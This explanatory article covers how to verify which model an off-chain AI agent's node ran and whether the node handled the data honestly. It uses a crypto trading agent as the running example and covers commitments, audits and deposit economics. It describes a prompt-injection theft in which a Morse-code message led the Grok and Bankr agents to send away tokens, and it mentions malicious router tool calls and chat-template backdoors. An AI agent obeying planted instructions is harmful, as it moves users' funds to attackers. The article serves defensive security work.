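# Verifying which model an off-chain AI agent ran and whether its node operator processed the data correctly

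## Off-chain agents, node operators and what there is to check

Verifiable inference is a field of computer security that deals with AI models running on machines their users do not control. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. The field's methods give users some evidence that the machine ran the advertised model, followed the agreed procedure and did not mishandle the data. This evidence is most needed when AI agents, which are programs that use a model to choose and take actions, trade or pay on a blockchain, because mistaken blockchain transfers, unlike many bank transfers, generally cannot be reversed.

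Developers of decentralised networks describe the problem in much the same terms. Oasis' *Five Verification Methods for AI Agents*, an undated post from a blockchain company, lists three things that will need verifying once enough value depends on such models: which model the operator used, whether the operator handled the data properly, and whether the job ran as expected. Oasis sells one of the solutions, but this list does not depend on its product.

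### Why the model runs somewhere else

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called validators, maintain together. Every validator executes each submitted transaction and compares its result with the others'. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger, run the same way. This means nobody has to trust any particular machine, but every validator has to repeat the same work.

That is practical for adding and subtracting balances, but not for running a language model. Ethereum, the best-known smart-contract blockchain, assigns an amount of "gas" to every elementary operation and caps the total gas in each block of transactions. Virani (2026), in *AZR*, points out that even a modest transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) would exceed that cap by many orders of magnitude. A rough calculation supports this. A model with 7 billion weights, or learned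 numbers, needs about 7 billion multiplications and as many additions for each token, the word fragment it reads or writes. At Ethereum's traditional rates of 5 gas per multiplication and 3 per addition, that comes to 56 billion gas. The cap was 60 million gas per block at the end of 2025, so the arithmetic for one token would fill more than 900 blocks, or about three hours of the entire network's capacity, not counting the gas needed to store or read the weights.

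Validators must also agree to the last bit, and different graphics processors (GPUs) round the same sum slightly differently.

The model runs off-chain, on an ordinary computer belonging to a person or firm called the node operator. The operator sends back an answer, and the contract or agent acts on it. This loses the replication that made the blockchain trustworthy, because only one machine has done the work and nobody has repeated it. Virani gives the example of an agent that bases a six-figure liquidation, a forced sale of a borrower's collateral, on an off-chain model's output.

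### One request from start to finish

Suppose an agent manages a $50,000 position in some crypto token and consults a model every hour.

1. The agent gathers data: a price from a price feed, its own balances from the ledger, perhaps a few headlines.
2. It puts the data into a template with its standing instructions, asks for SELL, HOLD or BUY, and sends this prompt to the node. Often the prompt travels through a router, a company that forwards requests to whichever provider is available.
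3. The node's software adds the model's own formatting and cuts the text into tokens, each of which is a number in a fixed vocabulary.
4. The model passes those numbers through its layers of weights and produces logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary.
5. The software turns the logits into probabilities and picks a token at random in accordance with them. This is sampling.
6. The new token joins the input, and the node repeats the last two steps until the model emits a stop marker or reaches a length limit. The node converts the tokens back to text and returns it.
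7. The agent reads the text, builds a transaction, signs it with its private key and submits it. The validators check the signature and the balance. They see nothing of what went before.

Sampling can change an agent's answer even if nobody touches the model. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature. A higher T makes the probabilities more even. If the logits for SELL, HOLD and BUY are 2, 1 and 0, T is 1, and we ignore all other tokens, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.67 gives SELL, one from 0.67 to 0.91 gives HOLD, and a higher one gives BUY. All three are valid outputs of the same model on the same prompt, so whoever chooses the random number can choose the trade.

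### Three claims, and how each can fail alone

*Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs for language models, expresses correct execution as y = F(W, x, r). Here x is the prompt, y is the output, W is the model's weights, r is the random seed used for sampling, and F is the whole procedure that produces y from W, x and r. The operator must have fixed W publicly in advance and must not have chosen r.

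The equation helps separate three claims. The model claim is that W is the advertised set of weights, and it concerns step 4. The computation claim is that the node followed F with the proper r, from cutting up the text to the final stop marker (steps 3 to 6). The data claim has two parts. The first is that the model received the x the agent sent and the agent received the y the model produced, which concerns the handovers on either side of the node's work. The second is that nobody kept the data or passed it on. The equation has no symbol for this. A node can compute y correctly and still keep a copy of x, so no proof of the equation can show whether anyone did.

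An operator can run the wrong model while doing everything else correctly. For example, it might advertise a model with 70 billion weights but, at a busy hour, send the agent's request to one from the same family with 8 billion. The software still samples with the agreed seed, returns the text unaltered and deletes the prompt. The agent is unlikely to notice, since the smaller model also writes fluently and answers SELL or HOLD. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) holds that a client cannot detect such swaps from the visible text if the provider makes them rarely enough. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also calls judging by the output unreliable, even when the answers are good.

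The computation claim can be false even when the operator loads the right weights and leaves the prompt intact, so checking only those two things would miss the problem. Suppose the operator has a bet that pays if the agent holds. The first draw is 0.31, which means SELL. The operator discards it and redraws until a number falls between 0.67 and 0.91, the range for HOLD. This takes about four attempts on average and almost no extra computation, because the logits have already been computed. This is targeted manipulation, in which the operator alters one output because money depends on it, rather than to save on hardware.

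A node may run the right model correctly and still mishandle the data, for example by writing every prompt to a log that an intruder later copies. In autumn 2026, Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the security company Dragos had planted canary tokens in two million prompts. Canary tokens are unique fake secrets whose use shows that somebody has read them. They included login keys to an empty cloud account, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), so any attempt to log in could be traced to a particular prompt. Moore found three breached providers, and others that ignored settings telling them not to store data. The router OpenRouter then dropped three providers and removed the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, according to its announcement, *Data Processing Incidents on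 Inference Providers* (2026). These incidents don't show which models the providers ran or how well they ran them. But a leak alone can harm a trading agent, because whoever reads the prompt learns its position and can trade ahead of it.

### Hashes, commitments and proofs

Most of the stricter checks rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string; the widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing a single bit produces an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

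A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a short published value that fixes some data. If an operator publishes the hash of a file today and hands over the file next month, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the file hasn't changed. If the data are easy to guess, a bare hash reveals them, because an observer could hash SELL, HOLD and BUY and see which one matches. To prevent this, the operator usually adds a long random string to the data before hashing and reveals both together later.

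Model weights run to many gigabytes, and a checker may want to look at only a small part of them. A Merkle tree makes this possible. Cut the weights into four pieces A, B, C and D, write H for the hash function, and hash in pairs:

```
hA  = H(A)     hB = H(B)     hC = H(C)     hD = H(D)
hAB = H(hA, hB)              hCD = H(hC, hD)
root = H(hAB, hCD)
```

The operator publishes only the root. To show later that C is the third piece, it gives the checker C, hD and hAB. The checker hashes C, combines the result with hD to get hCD, combines hAB with hCD, and compares the result with the published root. A substitute for C would pass only if the operator had found two inputs with the same hash. The checker needs only two extra hashes and never sees A, B or D. For a million pieces, twenty extra hashes are enough. Song uses such a tree to commit to the intermediate values of a computation as well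 as its weights, so that a checker can check a few of them at random.

A commitment shows what the operator promised to run, but not that the operator ran it. Proving that requires a protocol between two parties, which Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) set out for language models. The prover, here the service, must convince the verifier, here the client, that it ran the inference correctly, without the verifier having to rerun the model. A usable protocol nearly always accepts honest provers and almost never accepts dishonest ones. On a blockchain, the verifier may be a smart contract, in which case the check must fit within the gas limit.

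The problem is older than language models. In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed that a checker can confirm a long computation by inspecting a tiny part of a suitably encoded record of it, and Silvio Micali turned related ideas into short certificates a few years later. Practical checks were cruder. SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life, sent each piece of work to at least two machines and accepted a result when enough of them agreed. This caught both broken computers and volunteers who returned plausible numbers without doing the work. Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno formally defined "verifiable computation" in 2010, requiring that checking take much less effort than computing, but their construction needed far too much computation to be usable. Two years later Srinath Setty and colleagues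 reduced the computation needed for another approach by a factor of about 10^20, and still called the result practical only "sometimes" in their paper's title. Virani credits a system named SafetyNets with the first such proofs for neural networks, and in November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that handles a language model with 400 billion weights.

### What correct execution leaves open

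Even if all three claims hold, the answer may still be false. Ambient sells such checks, and its page *Verified Inference* acknowledges that verification establishes which system produced an answer but not whether the answer is true. If somebody has manipulated the price feed in step 1, the right model will reason correctly from a wrong price. Song states that a proof does not cover whether data from outside tools is true.

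A correct run also doesn't show that the model is well behaved. A commitment fixes the model's weights but doesn't reveal whether they contain a hidden flaw. If a headline containing a planted instruction reaches the model unaltered and the model obeys it, every check still passes. Oasis sets aside alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match its users', before it compares methods. A verifier is even less able to determine whether the trade was wise, since a sound model with accurate data can recommend a purchase the day before a crash.

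Checks on the node also don't cover the steps the agent performs itself (steps 1, 2 and 7). Someone runs the agent's software too, and verifying the node's HOLD does little good if that software reads it as SELL.

Song's proof that "the model ran" establishes only that the provider has a consistent record of the computation, which any processor could have made at any time. That is enough against a provider trying to save money, because making the record afterwards costs at least as much as doing the work honestly. But Song does not promise to catch small changes to the output by a provider that has already done the full computation, and in the trading example the entire decision is a single token.

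Ambient makes a fair case for checking anyway. Tests of a model's accuracy or safety apply only to the model tested, so they are no guide to how an agent will behave if its operator can secretly run a different one.

The checks now on offer fall into six families:

- Ordinary test queries: the client sends prompts and compares the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, with no help from the operator.
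- Recomputation: another machine with the same weights repeats some or all of the work, or rechecks small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, as in *TOPLOC*.
- Deposits and challenges: the operator locks up money and loses it if a challenger proves cheating, which requires, as Virani stresses, at least one honest challenger who is online and has a reason to bother.
- Trusted hardware: a chip signs a certificate of the code running in a protected area, and the client can check it before sending a prompt, as Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains.
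- Cryptographic proofs: the operator proves that the committed weights produced the answer, at 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time for FlashProve, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.
- Data-handling tests: the client plants canary tokens and waits, knowing that a token somebody uses proves a leak and that an unused one proves nothing.

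## Working out what a dishonest operator could gain

Whether any of these checks is worth its cost depends on what the operator could gain by cheating. On a single request, that may be a fraction of a cent in electricity or everything in the agent's wallet. A deposit just large enough to deter cheating to save electricity is far too small to protect the wallet.

### Cheats that save computation

Song lists seven ways in which a provider that holds the advertised weights can do less work than the customer paid for:

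- Smaller model: the node answers with a smaller or older model, or with one trained to imitate the advertised model, perhaps only at busy times.
- Lower precision: the node stores the model's numbers in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Weights of 4 bits take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones.
- Skipped work: the node leaves out some of the model's layers. Some models send each token to several specialised sub-networks, called experts, and there the node can use fewer of them.
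- Shortened context: the node drops the oldest part of the prompt, or throws away stored intermediate results about it.
- Changed hidden prompt: providers often add instructions of their own to the customer's text. The node can substitute different ones, or have the model reason less before it answers.
- Unchecked draft tokens: many servers let a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. This is faster than having the large model write them one at a time, and the check keeps the output faithful to the large model. A dishonest node skips the check.
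- Replayed answers: the node returns a stored answer to an identical or similar earlier request.

The damage to the trading agent varies widely with how the operator cheats. Running the model at slightly lower precision might almost never change the agent's hourly decision. Replaying an old answer could make it sell based on yesterday's price, and shortening the context could remove its standing instruction never to trade more than $5,000 at once.

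An operator can also try to pass off a small model's answer as the advertised model's. It writes the text with the small model, then runs the advertised model once over the finished text to produce the internal records that a checker might ask for. Reading a text in one pass costs much less than writing it token by token. Song calls this laundering, and treats it as legitimate only if every token in the answer obeys the agreed sampling rule.

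These forms of cheating earn an operator little per request. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market in which owners of home graphics cards sell inference, and points out that as long as honest work is profitable, cheating on a job saves less than the fee. An early version of the market, BeeNet, pays owners $0.056 per million output tokens, so an answer of 1,000 tokens earns about six thousandths of a cent. Electricity costs the owner between $0.005 and $0.078 per million tokens, depending on how many requests the card handles at once. At the top of that range, honest work loses money, so owners have more reason to cheat.

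Larger models cost more to run, so a dishonest operator can save money by running a smaller model than the one promised. At $10 per million tokens, the operator charges 2 cents for a 2,000-token answer. A node that handles 2,000 such requests a day could therefore save at most $40 a day, even by cheating on all of them. To make a significant amount this way, the operator has to cheat thousands of times, which gives a checker thousands of chances to notice.

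### Altering one answer

Targeted manipulation needs no saving at all. The node can run the full model, pay for all the electricity and then change one word.

The gain is easiest to see when an agent acts through tool calls. The model's output then names a function, such as a transfer, and its inputs, such as an amount and an address. An operator that replaces the address with its own receives the money directly. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes this danger for routers, which see each request and answer in plain text. If someone changes a tool call on the way, the agent executes the changed version. An ordinary node has the same access to requests and answers.

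If the model can only answer SELL, HOLD or BUY, the operator has to profit indirectly. It might buy a thinly traded token, make the agent buy it at a higher price, and sell its own tokens to meet that demand. Other traders will take part of the agent's loss, so the operator gains less than the agent loses. But a side bet on the agent's decision could pay more than the agent owns. The balance the agent can spend in one decision is therefore a sensible first estimate of the operator's gain, though not a strict upper limit. Virani uses a similar measure, the money a wrong result would put at risk, such as the full value of a trading position.

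There is some evidence that intermediaries alter answers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers, of which nine (2%) inserted malicious tool calls and 18 abused login credentials that passed through them. The study covered routers rather than nodes, and we can't infer from these figures what share of requests the routers changed. They do show that some intermediaries have already found tampering worthwhile.

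Some economic analyses leave out the largest possible gain, which is what an operator could earn by changing the result. *TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) distinguishes "cheap cheating", such as using a smaller model, from "targeted cheating", in which the operator hides a deliberate change inside the small rounding differences that the paper's checks tolerate. It concludes that targeted cheating doesn't pay, because the attack costs much more than the fee for the job. But the calculation counts only the fee as income. A $50 attack would lose money if the operator earned only a 2-cent fee, but would be very profitable if the changed result were worth $200,000 to the operator. In the paper's experiments, hidden changes never flipped the model's decision under the tighter of two tolerances, so the checks may still stop targeted cheating even where the economic argument fails. An operator could also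 change the decision without hiding it and hope that nobody checks that job.

### How much money agents control

Estimates for 2026 range from under a million dollars to nearly five billion, mainly because the people counting mean different things by "agent".

*Will Agents take over DeFi?*, published on 16 April 2026 by the crypto trading and investment firm DWF Labs, puts the assets held by agents at over $39 million. DeFi, or decentralised finance, means lending and trading through smart contracts. The figure mainly covers deposits that users made directly with agents and excludes money that reaches agents through vaults, which are smart contracts that pool and invest deposits. About half of the total, $19 million, was with ARMA, a Giza product that moves deposits between lending services in search of higher interest.

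ARMA had also generated over $4 billion in trading volume, roughly 210 times the money it managed, because volume counts the same dollar each time it moves. Volume gives an idea of how many decisions an operator could interfere with, but it overstates how much they could steal, because they can steal each dollar only once. DWF Labs' estimate that "automated and agentic" activity makes up 19% of everything on blockchains is even less useful here, since it includes ordinary bots.

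Cambrian's second-quarter *The Agentic Finance Landscape Report* (2026) breaks deposits down by blockchain: $12 million on Base, $7 million on Arbitrum and $417,000 on Ethereum. It also reports that the products with the most money still allocate it by fixed rules and use language models for research or talking to the user. Cambrian classes ARMA as rule-based. If that is right, about half of DWF Labs' $39 million isn't exposed to model substitution, because no language model allocates it.

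On 26 November 2026, *Agents in vaults*, from the vault-tracking website ASPERN, counted $4.68 billion in 356 vaults where ASPERN had observed automated execution that the managers had not declared. The 2,392 vaults whose managers did declare it, or that ran on platforms built for software, held only $669,400 in total. A month earlier, ASPERN's *The autonomous share of capital* had cautioned that it was not claiming every automated manager was an AI system. Some of the $4.68 billion could be managed by simple scripts that rebalance a portfolio every night.

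ASPERN's *Where the money moves* explains that the tracker's figures also exclude money agents hold on centralised exchanges, because it reads only public data from blockchains and trading venues. ASPERN's all-time total for payments between agents fell from $1.0 million on 29 October to $170,213 four weeks later. An all-time total cannot fall on its own, so ASPERN must have changed its data or its method.

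None of these sources gives a figure for the money directed by a language model on somebody else's machine, which is the amount that matters most here. The tens of millions that DWF Labs and Cambrian report, minus the rule-based share, look like a better guide to it than ASPERN's billions. For someone setting up a check, the total matters less than the balance one agent can move before a person intervenes.

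### Losses so far

The best-documented loss took place on 4 May 2026. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker used a message in Morse code to trick two AI agents into sending away 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. The agents were Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankr, which creates a crypto wallet for every X account that interacts with it.

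According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions. The attacker then used a carefully worded reply to get Grok to issue a transfer instruction, which Bankr signed and broadcast. AMBCrypto cites reports that the attacker returned 80% to 88% of the money under public pressure, though these reports lacked full official confirmation.

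Bankr blamed the theft on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. Checks on the node don't catch this. No account of the theft mentions a substituted model.

Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* recalls an earlier case in which an OpenAI developer's bot misread a transfer request and sent a stranger its entire holding of a joke cryptocurrency, worth $250,000. The outlet attributes that loss to a coding error. Binance's investigation of the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange in October 2026 described the hijacking of an AI tool, and neither case involved a substituted model.

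The known losses came from hostile input, faulty code and stolen access. This doesn't establish that nodes have behaved honestly, because cheating by a node would be harder to detect. A drained wallet shows a transfer to a stranger, but an operator that reruns the model until it answers HOLD leaves a record that looks like an ordinary trading decision that lost money, so the owner has little reason to investigate.

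The Grok case gives a realistic idea of how much a dishonest operator could gain from a manipulation. A node operator who could write the same transfer into the model's answer could have taken the same tokens without using Morse code.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an operator gains g by cheating on one job. Somebody audits each job with probability q, and an audit of a dishonest job exposes the cheating with probability d. An exposed operator loses S, which may consist of a deposit, unpaid earnings or both. The chance of exposure is q × d, so cheating adds this much to the operator's expected profit:

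```
g − q·d·S
```

Cheating doesn't pay if the result is zero or less, which means

```
S ≥ g / (q·d)
```

Lin and Zhang prove the same condition for their market. If auditors check 5% of jobs and recognise 95% of the dishonest ones they check, the chance of catching a dishonest job (q × d) is 0.0475, so the operator must stand to lose about 21 times what it could gain. A potential loss of 42 cents is enough to deter a saving of 2 cents, but deterring a $200,000 manipulation, the top of the OECD's range for the Grok theft, takes about $4.2 million.

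This assumes that an exposed operator keeps what it gained. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a network of operators with deposits, assumes that an exposed operator gains nothing. Its formula for expected profit is (1 − π)G − πS, where π is the probability of a challenge, G is the gain and S is the penalty. With q × d in place of π, the necessary penalty falls by exactly g, from $4.2 million to $4.0 million in the example. The proportional difference grows as exposure becomes more likely. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on supply-chain fraud, calculates that at a 50% chance of exposure, the deposit must be twice as large if the operator keeps the gain. The paper recommends planning for that case unless detection reverses the gain. Assuming that the operator keeps the gain is right for a blockchain, where a thief can move stolen tokens on within minutes.

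By the same formula, a $10,000 deposit covers decisions worth up to $475 if the audits stay the same. Auditing every job instead of one in twenty would cut the deposit needed for the $200,000 decision to about $210,500.

Lin and Zhang prefer to avoid large deposits. Their market withholds each worker's earnings for a set period, seven days in their main example, and confiscates them if it confirms cheating. Over seven days, a node that handles 2,000 jobs a day at 2 cents each would have $280 at risk. That is more than 600 times the amount needed to deter a 2-cent saving, but about one fifteen-thousandth of the amount needed to deter the $200,000 manipulation.

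False alarms make very large penalties hard to use. If an audit wrongly condemns an honest job with probability f, an honest operator loses q × f × S per job on average. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand and a deposit of $4.2 million, that loss is about $210 per job. The fee is 2 cents, so no sensible operator would accept the work.

Lin and Zhang derive a general limit from this. If honest operators will put up with losing at most a share ε of their fee r, a workable audit rate exists only when

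```
f/d ≤ ε·r/g
```

When an operator cheats to save on compute, the gain g is at most about the fee r. With ε at 1% and d at 0.9, auditors can then wrongly condemn up to 0.9% of the honest jobs they examine. With a 2-cent fee and a $200,000 gain, that limit falls to about one in a billion. An exact comparison of outputs on identical machines might come near that rate, but a statistical test of whether two answers look alike won't. The other remedy is to raise the fee along with the value of the decision.

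The value of d also depends on how the operator cheats. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, puts the chance of detecting manipulated timing at about zero under its weakest checks and above 90% under its strongest. An audit of a trading agent may reliably detect the wrong model but miss that the operator kept redrawing the output until it got HOLD. If d for this kind of redrawing is 1%, the $200,000 decision requires a deposit of $400 million.

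The condition protects each job separately only if auditors can stop a cheating operator before its next opportunity. Suppose one node serves ten agents, each with $200,000, and alters all ten answers within a minute. The chance that audits expose at least one is about 39%, so with a deposit of $4.2 million the expected penalty is $1.6 million, less than the $2 million gain. The deposit has to be large enough for the expected penalty to cover everything the node could take before the first verdict, which here requires about $5.2 million.

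A deposit deters only the person who would lose it. An employee of the operator, or an intruder on its machine, can take the $200,000 while the operator forfeits the $4.2 million deposit.

### What random audits catch

Random audits work well against an operator that cheats all the time. Let c be the share of jobs on which it cheats. One randomly chosen audit misses the cheating with probability 1 − c, and n independent audits all miss it with probability (1 − c)^n. The chance of finding at least one dishonest job is therefore

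```
1 − (1 − c)^n
```

if auditors recognise every dishonest job they examine. Song applies the same formula within a single answer, where the auditor samples pieces of the computation instead of whole jobs.

| Share of jobs with cheating | Chance of finding it with 50 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 2,995 |
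| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 29,956 |

If an operator cheats on a fraction c of jobs, auditors need about 3/c audits for a 95% chance of catching it. When cheating is common, this chance falls only slightly if auditors fail to recognise some of the dishonest jobs they examine. For example, if the operator cheats on one job in ten and auditors recognise 95% of the dishonest jobs they examine, 50 audits still have a 99.3% chance of detecting the cheating.

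The operator must not be able to tell which jobs will be audited, or it will process only those honestly. Lin and Zhang's design selects the jobs to audit using a random number that becomes public only after the node has delivered its answer. Anyone can repeat the selection to confirm that nobody skipped an audit.

Random audits don't help much with a single altered answer. If auditors check 5% of jobs, they have a 5% chance of checking the altered one, however many honest jobs the operator also runs. The operator can also wait until the agent has the most to lose. Months of clean audits are good evidence that an operator isn't routinely saving money on the model, but they reveal little about what it will do when one answer is worth $200,000. Auditing every decision above a certain value would solve much of this problem, provided nobody can split a large request into smaller ones below the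 limit, an attack that Virani expects.

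## Writing down exactly what the node must run

An audit can expose a dishonest job only if the agent and the operator agreed beforehand on what counts as an honest one. Many requests specify little more than a model's name. The same name can refer to several revisions, retrained versions and compressed copies, and it doesn't specify the instructions and settings the model runs with.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signed answers from AI services, cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of 17 unofficial services that claimed to be compatible with official ones. Of the endpoints examined, 45.83% failed tests meant to identify the model. Some endpoints passed the identity test but still behaved differently from the official service, so even a correct model name doesn't fully specify what a node must run.

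### Nine things to fix

| Field | What to write down | What the node could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Hash of every file | Load an older, smaller or retrained model of the same name |
| Number format | Precision of the weights, intermediate values and stored context | Run at 4 bits when the customer expected 16 |
| Tokenizer | Hash of the vocabulary and splitting rules | Split the text differently, so that the model reads different tokens |
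| Chat template | Hash of the template | Add text the agent never sent |
| System prompt | Hash of all standing instructions, including the operator's own | Drop a trading limit |
| Sampling rule and seed | Temperature, stopping rule and the formula for the seed | Redraw until the answer suits, or cut it short |
| Context limit | Maximum length, and what happens to longer prompts | Discard the oldest part without notice |
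| Tools | Names, versions and permitted inputs | Use a different price source |
| Software version | Hash of the software image, GPU type and driver | Blame any mismatch on rounding |

Developers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them into the smaller quantised files that people run, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026). An honest node that loads a converted file can't match the hash of the developer's weights, so the specification has to name the converted file itself. A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, provides for signatures on both full-precision and quantised weights.

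The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the marked-up text format the model was trained on. GGUF, a common format for quantised models, stores it in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* warns that users generally assume the template only formats text, although anything it inserts reaches the model. In a harmless example from *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the template for one of the models tested, Dream-7B, adds the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", which the user never typed, while the template for another, LLaDA-8B, adds nothing.

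For sampling, the specification needs a seed that the operator can't choose. *Sable* derives it from values that are fixed before the model runs:

```
seed = SHA-256("seed", nonce, weight commitment, SHA-256(prompt), policy)
```

The nonce is a random 256-bit number that the client uses only once. The policy consists of the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end an answer. *Sable* includes the stopping rule because otherwise a valid answer cut off at any point would still count as valid. A node could then shorten "SELL if the price falls below $2" to "SELL".

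An operator who dislikes the result can still pretend the node crashed and ask the agent to try again. If every retry has a new nonce, the operator who wanted HOLD in the earlier example gets it after about three fake failures on average. Retries should reuse the original nonce.

The specification should account for tool results as well as tool names, because the results become part of the model's input. *EigenAI* lets the client's request include the root of a Merkle tree that commits to any outside documents and tool results. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a signed record of every tool call, containing the tool's name, the time, the number of results and hashes of the input and output. Comparing these records with the model's text reveals calls the model invented and results it left out. But an operator that controls the signing software can sign false records,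 so a data source such as a price feed should sign its own data.

*EigenAI* also fixes the GPU type and driver, since repeated runs give identical bytes only on the same setup. If the specification doesn't name them, an auditor who gets a different answer can't tell whether the operator cheated or used another graphics card.

### One hash for the whole configuration

Simply joining the fields and hashing the result would be unsafe, because the settings "1" and "50" would produce the same string, and so the same hash, as "15" and "0". Song puts a type and a length before each value in a request, and distinguishes a missing value from an empty one. Guan uses a standard form of JSON, a text format for structured data, which produces the same text whatever the order of the fields and whether a number is written as 1 or 1.0.

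With an encoding agreed, the operator can hash the fields in two groups and then combine them:

```
weights_id = H(weights, number format, tokenizer)
config_id  = H(salt, template, system prompt, sampling rule,
               context limit, tools, software)
commitment = H(weights_id, config_id)
```

This is a simplified version of Song's design, which separates the weights from the hidden prompts, templates and sampling key because the weights change less often. An operator that edits its prompt has to recompute config_id but doesn't have to rehash hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The salt is a random string that keeps outsiders from guessing a secret prompt.

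Changing any field changes the final commitment. The agent's developer stores the approved commitment in the agent or its smart contract, which rejects answers that refer to a different one. The operator should publish the commitment before it receives the first request, for instance in an on-chain registry of agents, so it can't choose the configuration to suit the request.

### A record for the trading agent

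The following record is for the hourly trading agent. The hashes are invented and shortened.

```
SPECIFICATION: the operator publishes this once
weights_id      4be1...
template        f3a8...
system_prompt   c07a...  "Answer SELL, HOLD or BUY.
                          Never trade more than $5,000 at once."
sampling        temperature 1, one token, seed derived from nonce
context_limit   8,192 tokens; refuse longer prompts
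tools           none
software        image 81d3..., H100 GPU, driver 580
commitment      a90e...
```

REQUEST: the agent signs and sends this with the prompt
commitment      a90e...
nonce           71c4...
prompt_hash     5d17...
sent            14:00:00
deadline        14:01:00

RECEIPT: the node signs and returns this with the answer
request_hash    e62b...  hash of the whole request
output_hash     39f0...  hash of the nonce and "HOLD"
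finished        14:00:04
```

When the answer arrives, the agent checks the node's signature and recomputes both hashes from its own copy of the request and the text it received. If a router has changed HOLD to SELL on the way, output_hash no longer matches.

Suppose the operator removes the $5,000 limit from the system prompt. This changes the hash in the `system_prompt` field, which changes the commitment. If the operator reports the new commitment, the change is immediately visible. A dishonest operator would run the altered prompt but copy the original commitment, a90e..., into its records, and the agent's own checks would all pass. Somebody could then detect the swap only by rerunning the job with the committed text or demanding a cryptographic proof against the commitment. In Song's system, such a proof covers the hidden prompt.

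The nonce exposes a replayed answer. At 15:00 the agent sends a new request with the nonce 0be2.... If the node returns the receipt from 14:00, request_hash doesn't match, even if the two prompts are identical. The operator could again get round the agent's check by signing a new receipt for the old answer, but the new nonce also produces a new seed. With the probabilities used earlier, an honest run would produce HOLD again only 24% of the time, so anyone who recomputed the job would find a mismatch 76% of the time.

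The timestamp is weaker evidence because the node writes it. An operator could compute BUY at 14:00:04, watch the market for 50 minutes and deliver the answer only if the trade had become profitable for the operator. The agent should therefore compare the deadline with its own clock, and a smart contract should compare it with the time of the current block.

Each receipt should also work only once, or somebody could submit the same BUY twice and make the agent buy twice. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) prevents this by marking a request as done in the same step that accepts its answer. Each of its signed records also refers to one request and session, so a record from another request fails the check.

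Routers complicate this because some of them alter requests for good reasons, such as to add a tracking number. Guan lets the client choose which fields the hash covers and which must stay absent, so that nobody can add them unnoticed. A trusted router can sign a statement of each change it makes. If the client marks the signed record as required, a service that can't supply one should return an error.

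### Open and closed weights

If the weights are open, anyone can download them, compute weights_id and compare it with the operator's. The developer can help by signing its release. NVIDIA, for example, signs models using the OpenSSF Model Signing format, in which one signature covers a list of hashes for all the model's files, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. A matching hash shows that the operator has promised to run the right file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then rerun a job to check whether the operator used that file.

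This comparison isn't possible with closed weights. The commitment is still of some use, because an operator that proves its answers against the same commitment in March and in June must have used the same weights both times. But the operator could have committed to a cheaper model from the start, and every later proof would correctly show that the cheaper model produced the answer.

Checking the advertised architecture doesn't solve the problem either. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, July 2026) showed that a valid proof over private, committed weights does not establish that a model of the advertised size did the work. The proof system is sound, but the customer has no independent reason to believe that the committed weights are those of the named model.

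A public release provides that reason. Gong and colleagues exclude from their finding deployments whose weights are public or tied to an outside reference. For a model that stays secret, the best substitute is an independent evaluation. The evaluator tests the model, obtains a proof against the commitment for each answer, and publishes a signed report containing the commitment and the scores. A customer can then check that the model now answering is the one that received those scores. Without proofs or some equivalent, the operator could give the evaluator a better model than it gives its customers.

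An evaluation doesn't show how many weights the model has, but a trading agent's owner should care more about how well the model performs. Its results also apply only to the configuration tested. If the operator changes the system prompt, weights_id stays the same, but the old scores may no longer reflect the agent's performance.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) find that developers in the language model supply chain rarely cryptographically bind claims about a release, including security scan results, to the files those claims describe. They propose checking such evidence before admitting a model to a trusted system.

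### Attempts at a standard record

If every network uses its own receipt format, agents need separate code to check each one. *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in March, proposes a common format. Its main concern is "model masquerading", in which an agent claims to use a capable, well-tested model but runs a cheaper one.

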